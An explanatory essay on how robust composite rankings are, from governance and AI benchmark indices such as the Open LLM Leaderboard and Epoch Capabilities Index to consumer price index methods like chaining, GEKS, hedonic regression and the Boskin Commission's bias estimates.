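The geometric mean changed the ranks most, especially in combination with equal weights. Many countries have zeros because they have no policy or initiative on some topic. To soften the effect of these zeros, the auditors added 50 to every pillar score before taking the geometric mean and subtracted 50 afterwards. Two equally weighted pillars with scores of 80 and 0 would have a plain geometric mean of 0, an adjusted one of 31 and an arithmetic mean of 40. Even with this adjustment, the geometric mean still changed the ranks a lot. Equal weights mattered because they raise the weight of civil society from 10% to 33%.

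The published intervals allow for equal weights but leave out the geometric mean. They rely on 15 rankings that use the arithmetic mean and linear normalisation, and they also drop each country's best and worst rank among the 15. Some of the intervals are still wide:

| Country | Published rank | Published interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
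| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

Adeleke and colleagues defend this choice because it is easier to interpret and matches how they built the index. They also consider the arithmetic mean appropriate in a field where many countries have only just begun to make policy. That is a reasonable argument for using the arithmetic mean in the index itself, but a weaker one for leaving the geometric mean out of the intervals, which are supposed to show how much the ranks depend on such choices. A reader can't tell from South Africa's interval how the country would rank if weak pillars counted more heavily. The OECD's approach is better because it reported results both with several aggregation methods and with the arithmetic mean alone, so readers can see how much settling on one mean affects the results.

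Uncertainty analysis can't test an alternative that nobody thought to include. Paruolo and colleagues call the method "invasive" because someone has to model every source of uncertainty explicitly. The OECD's experiment left out at most one of the eight technology components at a time and added no new ones, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the builders had looked for different data. Including too many alternatives is also a problem, because a method that no expert would defend makes every interval of ranks wider. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, an interval of ranks therefore has a width that depends partly on which alternatives the analysts thought of and how strictly they screened them.

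### Errors in the data

An index can give similar results under every formula and still be unreliable because its underlying data are wrong. In 2011 the economists Hendrik Wolff, Howard Chong and Maximilian Auffhammer studied three sources of error in the HDI: later data updates, formula changes, and the thresholds that divide countries into development categories. They estimated that up to 34% of countries were in the wrong category. For a country near a threshold, a small error in schooling or income can change its category.

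Errors can also arise when the scores come from judgement. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) rates how well 31 jurisdictions are prepared for the possibility of sentient AI. Language models scored each jurisdiction against a set of criteria, and reviewers then revised the scores. The choice of formula made little difference to the ranking. The rank correlation with the published order was 0.995 under equal weights and 0.982 under a geometric mean, and no jurisdiction moved more than five places under the geometric mean.

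Repeating the scoring made a much bigger difference. For the 15 jurisdictions with at least three rounds of scores, the standard deviation between rounds averaged 4.4 points, compared with only 9.1 between jurisdictions. The Netherlands' scores ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. Its published score of 32.35 puts it 19th, but 50.3 would have put it ahead of the United Kingdom, which leads with 49. Rost advises readers to rely on the index's five broad tiers rather than exact ranks, but the Netherlands' tier also depends on the scoring round, because its scores fall on both sides of the tier boundary at 40.

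AI benchmark scores contain at least two kinds of random error. A model may give a different answer when asked the same question again, and the questions are only a sample of those the designers could have written. Running the test ten times reduces the first kind of error but not the second.

The second kind is easy to estimate roughly. If a model scores p on a test with n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n). A score of 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points. In an index of ten such tests, each with a weight of 10%, the overall score has a standard error of √(10 × 0.5²), or about 1.6 points, so a 95% interval would extend about 3 points in each direction. The error in the *difference* between two models is usually smaller than this suggests, because both answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. A one-point lead in such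 an index would still be weak evidence that one model is better.

### BenchScope and the Open LLM Leaderboard

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) may contain the most detailed robustness test of an AI ranking among recent studies. It analyses version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face ranked 4,576 openly available models by the plain average of six tests. Few AI rankings have complete scores for so many models. However, these are older models, such as variants of Qwen2.5-72B, so the results don't show which current models are best or how reliable current indices are.

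The six tests were IFEval (following instructions), BBH (varied reasoning tasks), MATH (competition problems), GPQA (science questions), MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions in 14 subjects). To measure how much they overlap, Sha and Zhao use a quantity called effective dimensionality:

ED = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Each λ is the share of the variation in scores that one principal component captures. If six tests were unrelated and had equal spreads, each share would be one sixth and ED would be 6. If they all ranked the models identically, one component would capture all the variation and ED would be 1. On the leaderboard, the largest component captures 76% of the variation, and ED is 1.7.

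BBH and MMLU-Pro overlap most, with a rank correlation of 0.96. In the seven subgroups that Sha and Zhao checked, such as Qwen models or models above a certain size, the correlation ranged from 0.88 to 0.97. Removing MMLU-Pro changes ED by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which correlates least with the other benchmarks, changes it by 0.30.

Removing MMLU-Pro drops the leader to fourth place and puts a variant of Qwen2.5-72B first, even though the test seems redundant. This is probably because removing it also reduces the weight of the ability it shares with BBH. With all six tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro together make up a third of the average. Without MMLU-Pro, BBH alone makes up a fifth, and each of the other four tests rises from 17% to 20%.

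The rest of the ranking changed less. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, and Kendall's rank correlation of 0.946 means that only about 3% of pairs of models changed order. Nearly a third of the models (1,477) moved by more than 100 places, but 100 places is only about 2% of the list, and thousands of models, many of them closely related, must have very similar scores.

Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the leader under equal weights lost first place. They repeated this with different amounts of variation in the weights. Their settings imply the following standard deviations around the equal weight of 16.7%:

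| Standard deviation of each weight | Draws in which the leader changed |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 12% |
| 7 percentage points | 19% |
| 14 percentage points | 38% |
| 29 percentage points | 63% |

The figure of 38% comes from treating every possible set of weights as equally likely, and 23 different models took first place in those draws. Sha and Zhao conclude that first place is a matter of convention. This seems too strong, because many of those sets of weights almost ignore one or more of the tests, and few people would defend them. With modest changes, the leader kept its place about seven times out of eight. Still, a one-in-eight chance of a different winner is worth reporting next to the winner's name.

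The model with the highest average score ranked 441st on MATH. That put it in the top 10%, but someone who mainly needed competition mathematics would have had hundreds of better choices. No set of weights can solve this problem, because the model with the best average may not be the best on any single benchmark.

The choice of tests mattered too. Sha and Zhao tried every group of four tests. The group that best reproduced the full ranking changed the order of about 3% of pairs, and the worst changed about 12%. The best group includes both BBH and MMLU-Pro, even though they overlap heavily. This makes sense because the full ranking counts their shared ability twice, and a smaller group has to do the same to match it. Reproducing a ranking closely is therefore poor evidence that a set of tests is well balanced.

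Effective dimensionality also depends on which models are included. It was about 1.4 among fairly strong models and 2.5 among the very strongest. Rankings varied more from test to test among the strongest models, which helps explain why first place changed easily while the overall ranking was fairly stable.

The correlation between two tests can depend heavily on which models are included. Scores on MATH and MuSR have a correlation of about 0.5 across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, but −0.64 in a smaller sample of 188 mostly well-known models. If two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, no average with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ) / 2) with both of them. This limit is about 0.87 for the whole leaderboard but only 0.42 for the 188 models, so an average of the two tests would be a poor guide to at least one of them in the smaller sample.

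### Intervals for current AI indices

Epoch AI has published a 90% interval for each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index since the index adopted a Bayesian method in November 2026. These intervals are useful when some models have far fewer benchmark results than others. A model needs only four results to receive a score, and four should leave much more uncertainty than forty.

A Bayesian interval takes the formula and the data as given. If one number can describe a model's capability and the benchmarks are suitable, the interval shows how precisely the available scores determine that capability. It doesn't show how the score would change if Epoch had picked other benchmarks, allowed for separate abilities in coding and science, or treated perfect scores differently. The treatment of perfect scores drew an objection within two weeks.

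The interval may also miss errors that all push in the same direction. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can report their best results selectively and can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, in which case the index overestimates those models. Adding more results may not reduce this kind of error as it does random error. Epoch could test for it by refitting the index without developer-reported scores, then with one benchmark left out at a time, and publishing how far each model's rank moves.

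The weights of the Artificial Analysis index are public, so readers can estimate how much a lead depends on them. Suppose one model leads another by 20 points on a coding test and trails it by 20 on a science test. Moving 5 percentage points of weight from coding to science reduces its overall lead by 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much about the weights, and therefore about which model is ahead when the gap is a point or two. But closing the 12-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 would require moving 30 percentage points of weight from tests where the leader is 20 points ahead to tests where it is 20 points behind, and no single test in the index carries more than 15%.

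## How does a price index continue when its basket changes?

An inflation series has to run for decades, but households keep changing what they buy. Statistics offices therefore revise the basket of goods and services whose prices they track, then join the old and new segments into one series. Builders of AI capability indices face a similar task when they replace a test that is no longer useful.

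The main international guide to this work is the 2020 *Consumer Price Index Manual*. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) led its revision on behalf of six organisations. According to the IMF's *Update of the Consumer Price Index Manual*, the revision took six years, and the UN Statistical Commission endorsed the manual as an official standard in March 2020.

### Four index formulas

Suppose households buy ten packs each of coffee and tea a month, at £5 a pack. The price of coffee then doubles, and they switch to five packs of coffee and fifteen of tea.

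| | Old price | New price | Old quantity | New quantity | Old share of spending | New share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | £5 | £10 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 40% |
| Tea | £5 | £5 | 10 | 15 | 50% | 60% |

There are several reasonable ways to measure how much prices have risen. In the formulas below, p is a price, q is a quantity and s is a share of spending. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new periods, and Σ is the sum over all goods.

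| Index | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀ | £150 / £100 = 1.50 |
| Paasche | Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁ | £125 / £100 = 1.25 |
| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | √(1.50 × 1.25) = 1.369 |
| Törnqvist | (p₁ / p₀)^((s₀ + s₁) / 2), multiplied over all goods | 2^0.45 × 1^0.55 = 1.366 |

The Laspeyres index compares the cost of the old basket at old and new prices. It tends to overstate the rise in living costs, because people buy less of whatever has become expensive. The Paasche index makes the same comparison for the new basket and tends to understate the rise, because people wouldn't have chosen that basket at the old prices. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two. The Törnqvist index is a geometric mean of the price ratios, weighted by the average of each good's old and new spending shares.

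The Fisher and Törnqvist indices nearly always agree this closely. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, a draft chapter of the manual, treats them as targets that a consumer price index should approximate.

The Laspeyres index is also an average of the price ratios, weighted by the old spending shares: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.50. The weights come from calculating what the old basket would cost now, and benchmark scores have no equivalent calculation. An index builder could weight each test by how much customers spend on AI for that kind of work, but work that models can't yet do would then get no weight.

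### Weights from old spending data

The Fisher and Törnqvist indices need current spending data, which usually arrive late. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) had to base its 2026 weights on what households spent in 2024. It multiplied the spending on each category by the change in that category's prices since then, a step called price updating.

Price updating assumes that people keep buying the same quantities. In the example, coffee that used to cost £50 would now cost £100, so coffee's weight would rise from 50% to 67%. But these households now spend only 40% of their money on coffee. A Lowe index uses price-updated weights, while a Young index uses the old shares unchanged.

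The better choice depends on how readily people switch between products. If they don't switch at all, price updating is correct. If they buy half as much of a product when its price doubles, its share of spending stays about the same, so the old shares are correct. The IMF cites studies of Danish, American and New Zealand data in which the Lowe index rose faster than the Young index, and both rose faster than the Törnqvist index. It concludes that price updating may not be the best approach. The ONS still uses it, and ONS statisticians point to earlier research that found only a small bias.

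Price updating can also produce odd movements in the weights. The ONS uses December prices for the weights in its January index and January prices for the rest of the year. Air fares peak in December, so in 2026 the weight of air travel rose by 1.53 parts per thousand in January and fell by 1.47 in February.

### Updating weights, rebasing and re-referencing

People often confuse three operations because "base year" can mean the year of the weights, the year of the base prices or the year in which the index equals 100. For most of 2026, these three years differ in the UK index. The weights come from 2024 spending, while the ONS compares prices with those of January 2026 and sets the published index to 100 in 2015.

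| Operation | What changes | Effect on growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Updating weights | the spending figures behind the weights | changes growth from then on |
| Rebasing | the period that supplies the base prices, usually along with the weights | changes growth from then on, and past growth too if the office recalculates the old series |
| Re-referencing | the period that equals 100 | none, apart from rounding |

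Re-referencing an index means dividing all its values by the same number. In an example from the ONS, an index stands at 110 in December and 112.2 in January. Setting December to 100 makes January 112.2 / 1.10 = 102, so the rise in prices is still 2%.

Many published inflation rates changed when the ONS moved its reference year from 1996 to 2005, because it had calculated the old rates from index values rounded to one decimal place and calculated the new ones from unrounded values. It doesn't expect this to happen again.

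### How a chain link works

Suppose the old basket's index rises from 100 in year 1 to 110 in year 2. The statistics office then introduces a new basket, whose cost rises by 5% from year 2 to year 3. The chained index in year 3 is 110 × 1.05 = 115.5.

The office can link the old basket to the new one only if it prices both in year 2, the overlap period. If the new basket costs £200 in year 2 and £210 in year 3, prices have risen by 5%. Without the £200 figure, the office could only compare the old basket's £110 in year 2 with the new basket's £210 in year 3, and that difference mostly reflects the baskets' different contents.

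A statistical office therefore has to plan the overlap in advance. In the IMF's example, an office surveys household spending in 2015, processes the results and chooses products in 2016, and collects prices for both baskets throughout 2017. The new index starts in January 2018. The IMF prefers a full year of overlap when an office rarely changes its basket, because seasonal products such as strawberries or winter coats may have no sensible price in a single month. The IMF recommends updating the weights at least every five years. The UK updates its weights every year and uses December and January as link months.

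An office sometimes lacks earlier prices for a product it adds to its basket. In another of the IMF's examples, an office wants to extend its new basket back to 2015, but it didn't collect prices for brisket or corned beef then. It assumes that brisket rose in price as much as stewing beef, and corned beef as much as meat in general. These are reasonable guesses, but the more of them an office makes, the less the link depends on measured prices.

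For a capability index, the overlap consists of models that have taken both the old and the new tests. However, linking by multiplication doesn't always work for these indices. Prices have a natural zero, so it makes sense to say they rose by 5%. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural zero, so a link between two such scales would have to use differences in points instead of percentages.

### Why the United States gave up fixed weights

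Real GDP measures an economy's output with the effect of price changes removed. It uses the same formulas as a price index but swaps prices and quantities, so prices serve as the weights. Until 1996, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US figures, valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year.

This works badly when one sector grows quickly while its prices fall. In the following invented economy, the number of computers doubles every year and their price halves, while the output and price of everything else stay the same, so total spending stays at $1,000.

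| Year | Computers | Price of a computer | Everything else | Real GDP at year 0 prices | Chained real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $10.00 | $900 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 20 | $5.00 | $900 | $1,100 | $1,076 |
| 2 | 40 | $2.50 | $900 | $1,300 | $1,158 |
| 3 | 80 | $1.25 | $900 | $1,700 | $1,246 |

At year 0 prices, the economy grows by 10% in the first year and 31% in the third, although prices and quantities change in the same way every year. Growth appears to speed up because the calculation still values each computer at $10, which by year 3 is eight times its selling price. The chained series compares each year only with the one before. In each comparison, output grows by 10% at the earlier year's prices and by 5.3% at the later year's prices. The Fisher quantity index takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors and shows growth of 7.6% every year.

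Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated how fast the US economy would have grown in 1998 at the prices of different base years:

| Base year | Growth of real GDP in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Computing power was extremely expensive in 1970, so the computers of 1998 had an enormous value at 1970 prices. Whelan notes that his figures probably understate the problem, because they use broader categories than the BEA does. With 1992 as the base year, his method gives 5.5%, while the BEA's own fixed-weight calculation gave 6.6%. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* gives a chain-weighted figure of just under 4%.

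Before 1996, the BEA dealt with this by moving the base year forward every five years. That improved the figures for recent years but worsened those for earlier years, and it revised growth in a predictable direction. A move from 1990 to 1995 prices would have cut growth in 1998 by about two percentage points. The BEA reported in 1997 that such revisions had become an issue in debates about budget projections and monetary policy. It switched to chained Fisher indices in 1996 because chain-weighted growth doesn't depend on the choice of base year.

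An AI index with outdated weights is likely to err in the opposite direction and understate progress, because a benchmark score can't exceed 100%, while the number of computers can keep doubling. Once the best models are close to the maximum on an old test, their scores on it can barely rise, so the weight on that test limits how much the index can grow.

### Chained components don't add up

In the invented economy, the 80 computers of year 3 are worth $800 at year 0 prices, and everything else is worth $900. Together they are worth $1,700, but chained real GDP is $1,246. Anyone who subtracted the $800 of computers from chained GDP would get $446 for everything else and conclude that its output had about halved, when it hadn't changed.

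Whelan found economists making this mistake with real data. US real GDP grew by 3.8% a year from 1996 to 1998. Subtracting real computer output from the total suggests that the rest of the economy grew by only 2.1% a year. Its actual growth was 3.2%, so computers added 0.6 percentage points a year, not 1.7. Computer output grew by 60% a year, but computers made up only about 1% of spending.

The gap tends to widen with distance from the reference year, whether before or after it. Real investment in equipment, for instance, is a chained total of 24 categories. With 1992 as the reference year, their sum exceeded the total by 15% in 1998 and by 46% in 1960.

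Chained figures for components generally don't add up to the chained total, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a component's share. Between 1970 and 1998, the ratio of real investment in information technology to real investment in all equipment rose from 0.07 to 0.50, while information technology's share of equipment spending rose only from 22% to 34%. Whelan recommends using shares of actual spending, or each component's contribution to growth, because the contributions add up to the growth of the total. The ONS calculates similar contributions for inflation.

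Chaining successive versions of a capability index would have the same drawback, because readers could no longer split a model's score exactly into points from each test.

### Chain drift

Frequent chaining keeps the weights up to date, but it can also introduce an error called chain drift. Suppose one good's price goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1, while another's goes from 1 to 0.5 and back to 1. An index that averages the two price ratios at each step gives:

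| Average | First step | Second step | Chained index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 | (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Geometric mean | √(2 × 0.5) = 1 | √(0.5 × 2) = 1 | 1.00 |

Both prices are back where they started, but the arithmetic mean shows inflation of 56%, and another such cycle would raise the index by a further 56%. The geometric mean of the price ratios equals the ratio of the goods' geometric mean prices, so the prices between the first and last periods cancel out when the index is chained. The ONS considers the arithmetic version, the Carli index, inappropriate, and has traditionally used the geometric version, the Jevons index, for most of its lowest-level calculations. An AI index that chained the average percentage improvement from one release to the next would also drift upwards if scores on individual tests went up and down.

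A geometric mean can drift too if its weights change between steps. This often happens in supermarkets, because people stock up during a sale and then buy very little. In the next example, detergent A is half price in month 2, while detergent B always costs £1 and sells 100 packs.

| Month | Price of A | Packs of A | A's share of spending | Chained Törnqvist index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.00 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
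| 2 | £0.50 | 400 | 67% | 66.7 |
| 3 | £1.00 | 25 | 20% | 90.1 |
| 4 | £1.00 | 100 | 50% | 90.1 |

When A's price falls, A has an average weight of (50% + 67%) / 2 = 58%. When the price rises again, the average weight is only (67% + 20%) / 2 = 43%, so the index doesn't fully recover. In month 4, sales volumes return to normal but no price changes, so the index stays at 90.1. Each further sale like this one would lower the index by another 10%. De Haan and van der Grient (2011), in *Eliminating chain drift in price indexes based on scanner data*, likewise attribute drift to prices and quantities bouncing during sales.

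Statistics offices ran into this problem when they began to use scanner data, the records of what shops sell at their tills. Ivancic, Diewert and Fox studied 19 categories of supermarket goods in *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes* (2011). They calculated superlative indices, the class that includes Fisher and Törnqvist, with the data grouped by different lengths of time. The choice of grouping altered the estimated price change by 0.28% to 29.73%, depending on the category. For an index outside this class, the largest difference was over 46,000%. The superlative indices still drifted downward when the data were grouped by month, and in some cases even by quarter.

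Drift also occurs in goods other than groceries. The IMF's 2026 draft *Guidance Note on the incorporation of alternative data sources into CPI compilation* cites studies that found downward drift for televisions and other consumer electronics, probably because of seasonal swings in prices and sales.

### Comparing every month with every other

Comparing month 4 directly with month 1 would avoid the drift in the detergent example, since all prices are the same in both months. But this comparison can include only products sold in both months, and supermarkets change their ranges constantly. Some offices instead use the spending data only to filter out products that hardly anyone buys, and then chain an unweighted index. This reduces the risk of drift, but a product with annual sales of £10,000 then counts as much as one with £1 million.

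Ivancic and colleagues adapted a method called GEKS, which economists had developed to compare price levels between countries. It is a multilateral method, meaning that it compares many periods at once. To get from month a to month b, it takes every month m in a fixed window as a stopover and averages the results:

GEKS(a, b) = the geometric mean, over all months m, of T(a, m) × T(m, b)

Here T(a, m) is the Törnqvist index from month a to month m. A product that first appears in April and is still on sale in May affects the route through April, although it had no price in January.

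GEKS gives the same result whether two months are compared directly or through a chain of other months. A Törnqvist index run backwards is the inverse of the same index run forwards, so T(m, b) = 1 / T(b, m). If G(a) is the geometric mean of T(a, m) over all months m, then GEKS(a, b) = G(a) / G(b). Chaining through a third month c gives G(a) / G(c) × G(c) / G(b), where G(c) cancels to leave G(a) / G(b).

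For the four months of the detergent example, GEKS gives 100, 68.5, 97.4 and 100. Prices are back to normal in month 3, but the index is still 2.6% too low and doesn't return to its starting value until month 4. The error arises because one of the four routes from month 1 to month 3 goes through the sale, where the weights are lopsided. In a 25-month window with no other sales, that route would be one of 25, and the error would shrink to 0.4%. GEKS makes the comparisons consistent with one another but doesn't completely remove the effect of stockpiling.

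### Adding a month without revising the past

When data for a new month arrive, the window of a multilateral index moves forward, and every comparison within it can change, including those between earlier months. Statistics offices try hard to avoid such revisions to consumer price indices, because wages, pensions and contracts often depend on the published figures. Earlier comparisons in the Epoch Capabilities Index can also change when new data arrive.

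They therefore splice each new month onto the published series. The new window and the published series overlap in all but one month. For each overlapping month, the ONS divides the published value by the value in the new window. It then takes the geometric mean of these ratios and multiplies the new month's value by it. This is called a mean splice. With an invented window of only three months, it would look like this:

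| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published series | 100 | 102 | 103 | – |
| New window | – | 100 | 101.2 | 102.5 |
| Ratio | – | 1.0200 | 1.0178 | – |

The mean ratio is 1.0189, so the office publishes 102.5 × 1.0189 = 104.44 for April and does not revise the earlier months. Linking through February alone would give 104.55, and through March alone, 104.32. Averaging keeps the result from depending on a single link month that may have been unusual.

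Splicing is a form of chaining, so it brings back some of the drift that GEKS removes. Longer windows reduce this drift, and the ONS has chosen a 25-month window, as have most countries that use the method. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2022) compared several multilateral methods on household scanner data and recommended the same combination, a GEKS index built from Törnqvist indices and extended with a mean splice. The IMF is more cautious and recommends that offices test such methods carefully before adopting them, because each choice of formula, window and splice has drawbacks.

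### The UK's switch to supermarket data

The UK introduced this method for rail fares in 2023, second-hand cars in 2024 and groceries in March 2026. The ONS had been collecting 25,000 grocery prices a month in shops. It now receives scanner data for about half of the grocery market, which provide about 300 million price points. Staff still collect prices for the other half by hand and online.

The ONS divides a product's total sales by the quantity sold, which gives the average price customers paid after loyalty-card discounts and multi-buy offers. It also removes clearance sales, which it defines as a price cut of more than 50% together with a fall of more than 90% in the quantity sold. Otherwise the low price of a product's last few packs could pull the index down just before the product disappeared, with no later price rise to offset the fall.

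Multilateral methods cover only the lowest level of the index, such as rice from one retailer in Wales. Above that level, the ONS still uses annual, price-updated weights to combine the results and chain links to join the years. Each level uses the best formula its data allow. Tills record prices and quantities together, but figures for total household spending arrive much later.

Before the switch, the ONS tested the formulas on 4,935 of these low-level groups, using scanner data from 2019 to 2024. This gave about 275,000 annual inflation rates for each formula. As expected, the Laspeyres index was usually higher than the Fisher index and the Paasche index was usually lower. The new method and the old unweighted Jevons index were each as likely to be above the Fisher index as below it, but the Jevons index differed from it by much more.

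The switch made a big difference to some individual products but hardly any to overall inflation, probably in part because large errors in opposite directions can mostly cancel out in a national average. investingLive's *UK stats office to make methodology improvement to groceries basket in CPI* (2026) put the effect on past estimates of the consumer price index at −0.03%.

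## How do price indices handle new and improved products?

A chain link lets a statistics office replace a product without a jump in its index, but the office still has to decide how much of the price difference between the old and new products reflects quality. Sometimes simple arithmetic is enough. In an example from the IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, two units of a new product do the work of three units of the old one. If a unit of the new product costs twice as much, the quality-adjusted price has risen by a third, since 2 × 2/3 = 1.33. By the same reasoning, an airline that reduces legroom but keeps its fares the same has raised its quality-adjusted prices.

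### Matched models and overlap pricing

Most improvements have no such exchange rate, so statistics offices try to avoid comparing different products. Under the matched-model method, a price collector records the exact model and looks for the same one in the same shop every month. This works until the model disappears. *The Boskin Commission Report* (Gordon 2006) notes that about one in three items in the US index disappeared over a year.

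If the old and new models are on sale in the same month, the statistical office can use overlap pricing. Suppose an old phone costs £400 in March and its successor costs £500. In April the old phone is gone and the new one costs £490. The office treats the £100 gap in March as the value of the better quality and records a price fall of 2% from March to April.

This assumes that the extra quality is worth exactly what the seller charges for it. If the new phone is much better but also costs £400, buyers get more for their money, but the index doesn't move. A seller can also use a new model to hide a price rise, which the index then counts as quality. Gordon found this in Sears catalogues from 1914 to 1988. Sears tended to raise prices when it changed its models, so an index that compared only identical women's dresses rose 2.9 percentage points a year more slowly than one that also compared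 different dresses by their features.

Matched-model indices can therefore be biased in either direction. *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity* (Moulton, 2018) describes a related problem with estimating a missing price from the average price change of similar products. This method pulls the index towards no change, so it understates price falls in some categories and price rises in others.

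### A small hedonic regression

A hedonic regression estimates how much buyers pay for each feature, and uses this to compare products that were never on sale together. The simplest version is:

ln p = α + βq + δₜ

Here p is a product's price, q is its quality, β is the price premium for quality, and δₜ is the price level in period t at constant quality. In the following invented example, laptops differ only in memory:

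| Laptop | Year | Memory | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 GB | £400 |
| B | 1 | 16 GB | £500 |
| C | 2 | 32 GB | £500 |
| D | 2 | 64 GB | £625 |

The average price rises by 25%, from £450 to £562.50. In both years, doubling the memory adds 25% to the price. The year 2 laptops have four times the memory of the year 1 laptops, or two doublings, which multiply the price by 1.25² = 1.56. At constant memory, prices therefore fall by 20% (1.25 / 1.56 = 0.80). A matched-model index cannot be calculated, because no laptop was on sale in both years.

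Nobody sold a 32 GB laptop in year 1, so its year 1 price is an extrapolation from the regression. If the newer laptops also have better screens and the regression leaves out screen quality, the true price fall is larger than the estimated 20%.

In 1998, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began using hedonic adjustments for personal computers in the consumer price index. According to Moulton, this lowered the measured price change for computers by about 6.5 percentage points a year. Adjustments for televisions, washing machines and other goods had much smaller effects, and some raised measured inflation.

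### The Boskin Commission

In 1995 the Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin, to estimate how much the US consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) put the bias at 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 1.6. At 1.1 points a year, the overstatement reaches about 14% after 12 years. Because pensions and tax brackets were tied to the index, the bias would add about $1 trillion to the national debt by 2008, the commission calculated.

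Gordon, who was one of the five, revised the figures a decade later:

| Source of bias (percentage points a year) | Commission, for 1995–96 | Gordon, for 1995–96 | Gordon, for 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching between categories, such as apples and bananas | 0.15 | 0.45–0.50 | 0.4 (with the next row) |
| Switching within a category, such as two kinds of apple | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| Switching to cheaper shops | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
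| New products and better quality | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **1.1** | **1.2–1.3** | **0.8** |

The commission had no budget for new research, so it split the index into 27 categories and looked for existing studies of each. It found no reason to assume a quality bias in eight categories. For appliances and electronics, it estimated a bias of 5.6 percentage points a year, partly because video recorders and mobile phones had entered the index a decade or more after they went on sale, by which time their prices had fallen by 80% or more.

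Few critics disputed the figures for substitution, although these turned out to need the largest revision. Most objected to the 0.6 points for quality. They complained that the commission had extrapolated from products economists had studied to products they hadn't, and that it had paid too little attention to products that got worse. Gordon replies that assuming zero bias is also a guess. That justifies making an estimate but doesn't show that the estimate was accurate.

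Another objection was that the BLS already made large quality adjustments. An article in The New York Review of Books reported that some economists thought these adjustments were too large, perhaps by as much as the commission thought they were too small. Gordon points out that 1.65 of the 1.76 percentage points of reported adjustment came from linking a new item to the one it replaced, with no judgement about which was better. That weakens the claim that the BLS had already dealt with quality. But it doesn't refute the economists who thought the adjustments were too large, because linking can count a hidden price rise as an improvement in quality, as it would have with the Sears dresses.

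Gordon's later research on clothing and rents found that the index had understated inflation in both, which is why the table's quality bias falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A large upward bias can't have lasted for centuries. Gordon calculates that a bias of 1.5 points a year back to 1569 would imply that the typical income then was $5.60 a year in modern prices, enough for less than an ounce of potatoes a day.

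In 1999 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked the commission's former members how much bias remained, but did not check their answers. Four of them gave figures between 0.73 and 0.90. Moulton's estimate for 2018 is 0.85. These figures rely on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Gordon thinks the true bias is 1.0 or more, because none of the totals properly accounts for the value of entirely new products or longer lives.

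### The price of light

Lighting is an extreme case of price indices missing improvements in quality. Nordhaus chose it for *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality* because people have always wanted the same thing from lighting, although the technology has changed completely. A traditional index follows the price of candles, then lamp fuel, then electricity, and links the series without accounting for how much light each one gives.

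Light can be measured in lumen-hours, so an index can track the price of light itself instead of the prices of the products that provide it. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) presents Nordhaus's figures in this form, from prehistoric fires to 1992. Nordhaus found that traditional indices had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the 19th century. A modest bias of just under 4% a year, compounded over about 190 years, is enough to produce an error that large.

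Few products have such a convenient unit, and AI capability certainly doesn't.

### A price index for AI

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tries to measure the price of AI at constant capability. (Louis Zhu of Oxford University is not the Zhu behind the *Benchmark Health Index*.) The prices come mainly from Artificial Analysis web pages, including old copies in the Internet Archive, and cover 3,208 models from 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026. Zhu combines input and output token prices in a 3:1 ratio.

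Zhu measures quality with a latent-variable index, estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores collected by Epoch AI using nearly the same curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ten benchmarks taken by both older and newer models serve as anchors. Zhu fits these first and holds them fixed, so they set the scale for the other 54. The resulting capability estimates are used in the regression as memory was in the laptop example. Because the price premium for capability changes over time, Zhu runs the regression on 13 months of data at a time and chains the results.

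Zhu states the results in log points. A fall of x log points a year means that prices drop by a fraction 1 − e^(−x):

| Version of the paper | Period | Matched models | Constant capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | January 2025 to August 2026 | 0.10 (10% a year) | 0.73 (52% a year) |
| Current | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.07 (7% a year) | 0.51 (40% a year) |

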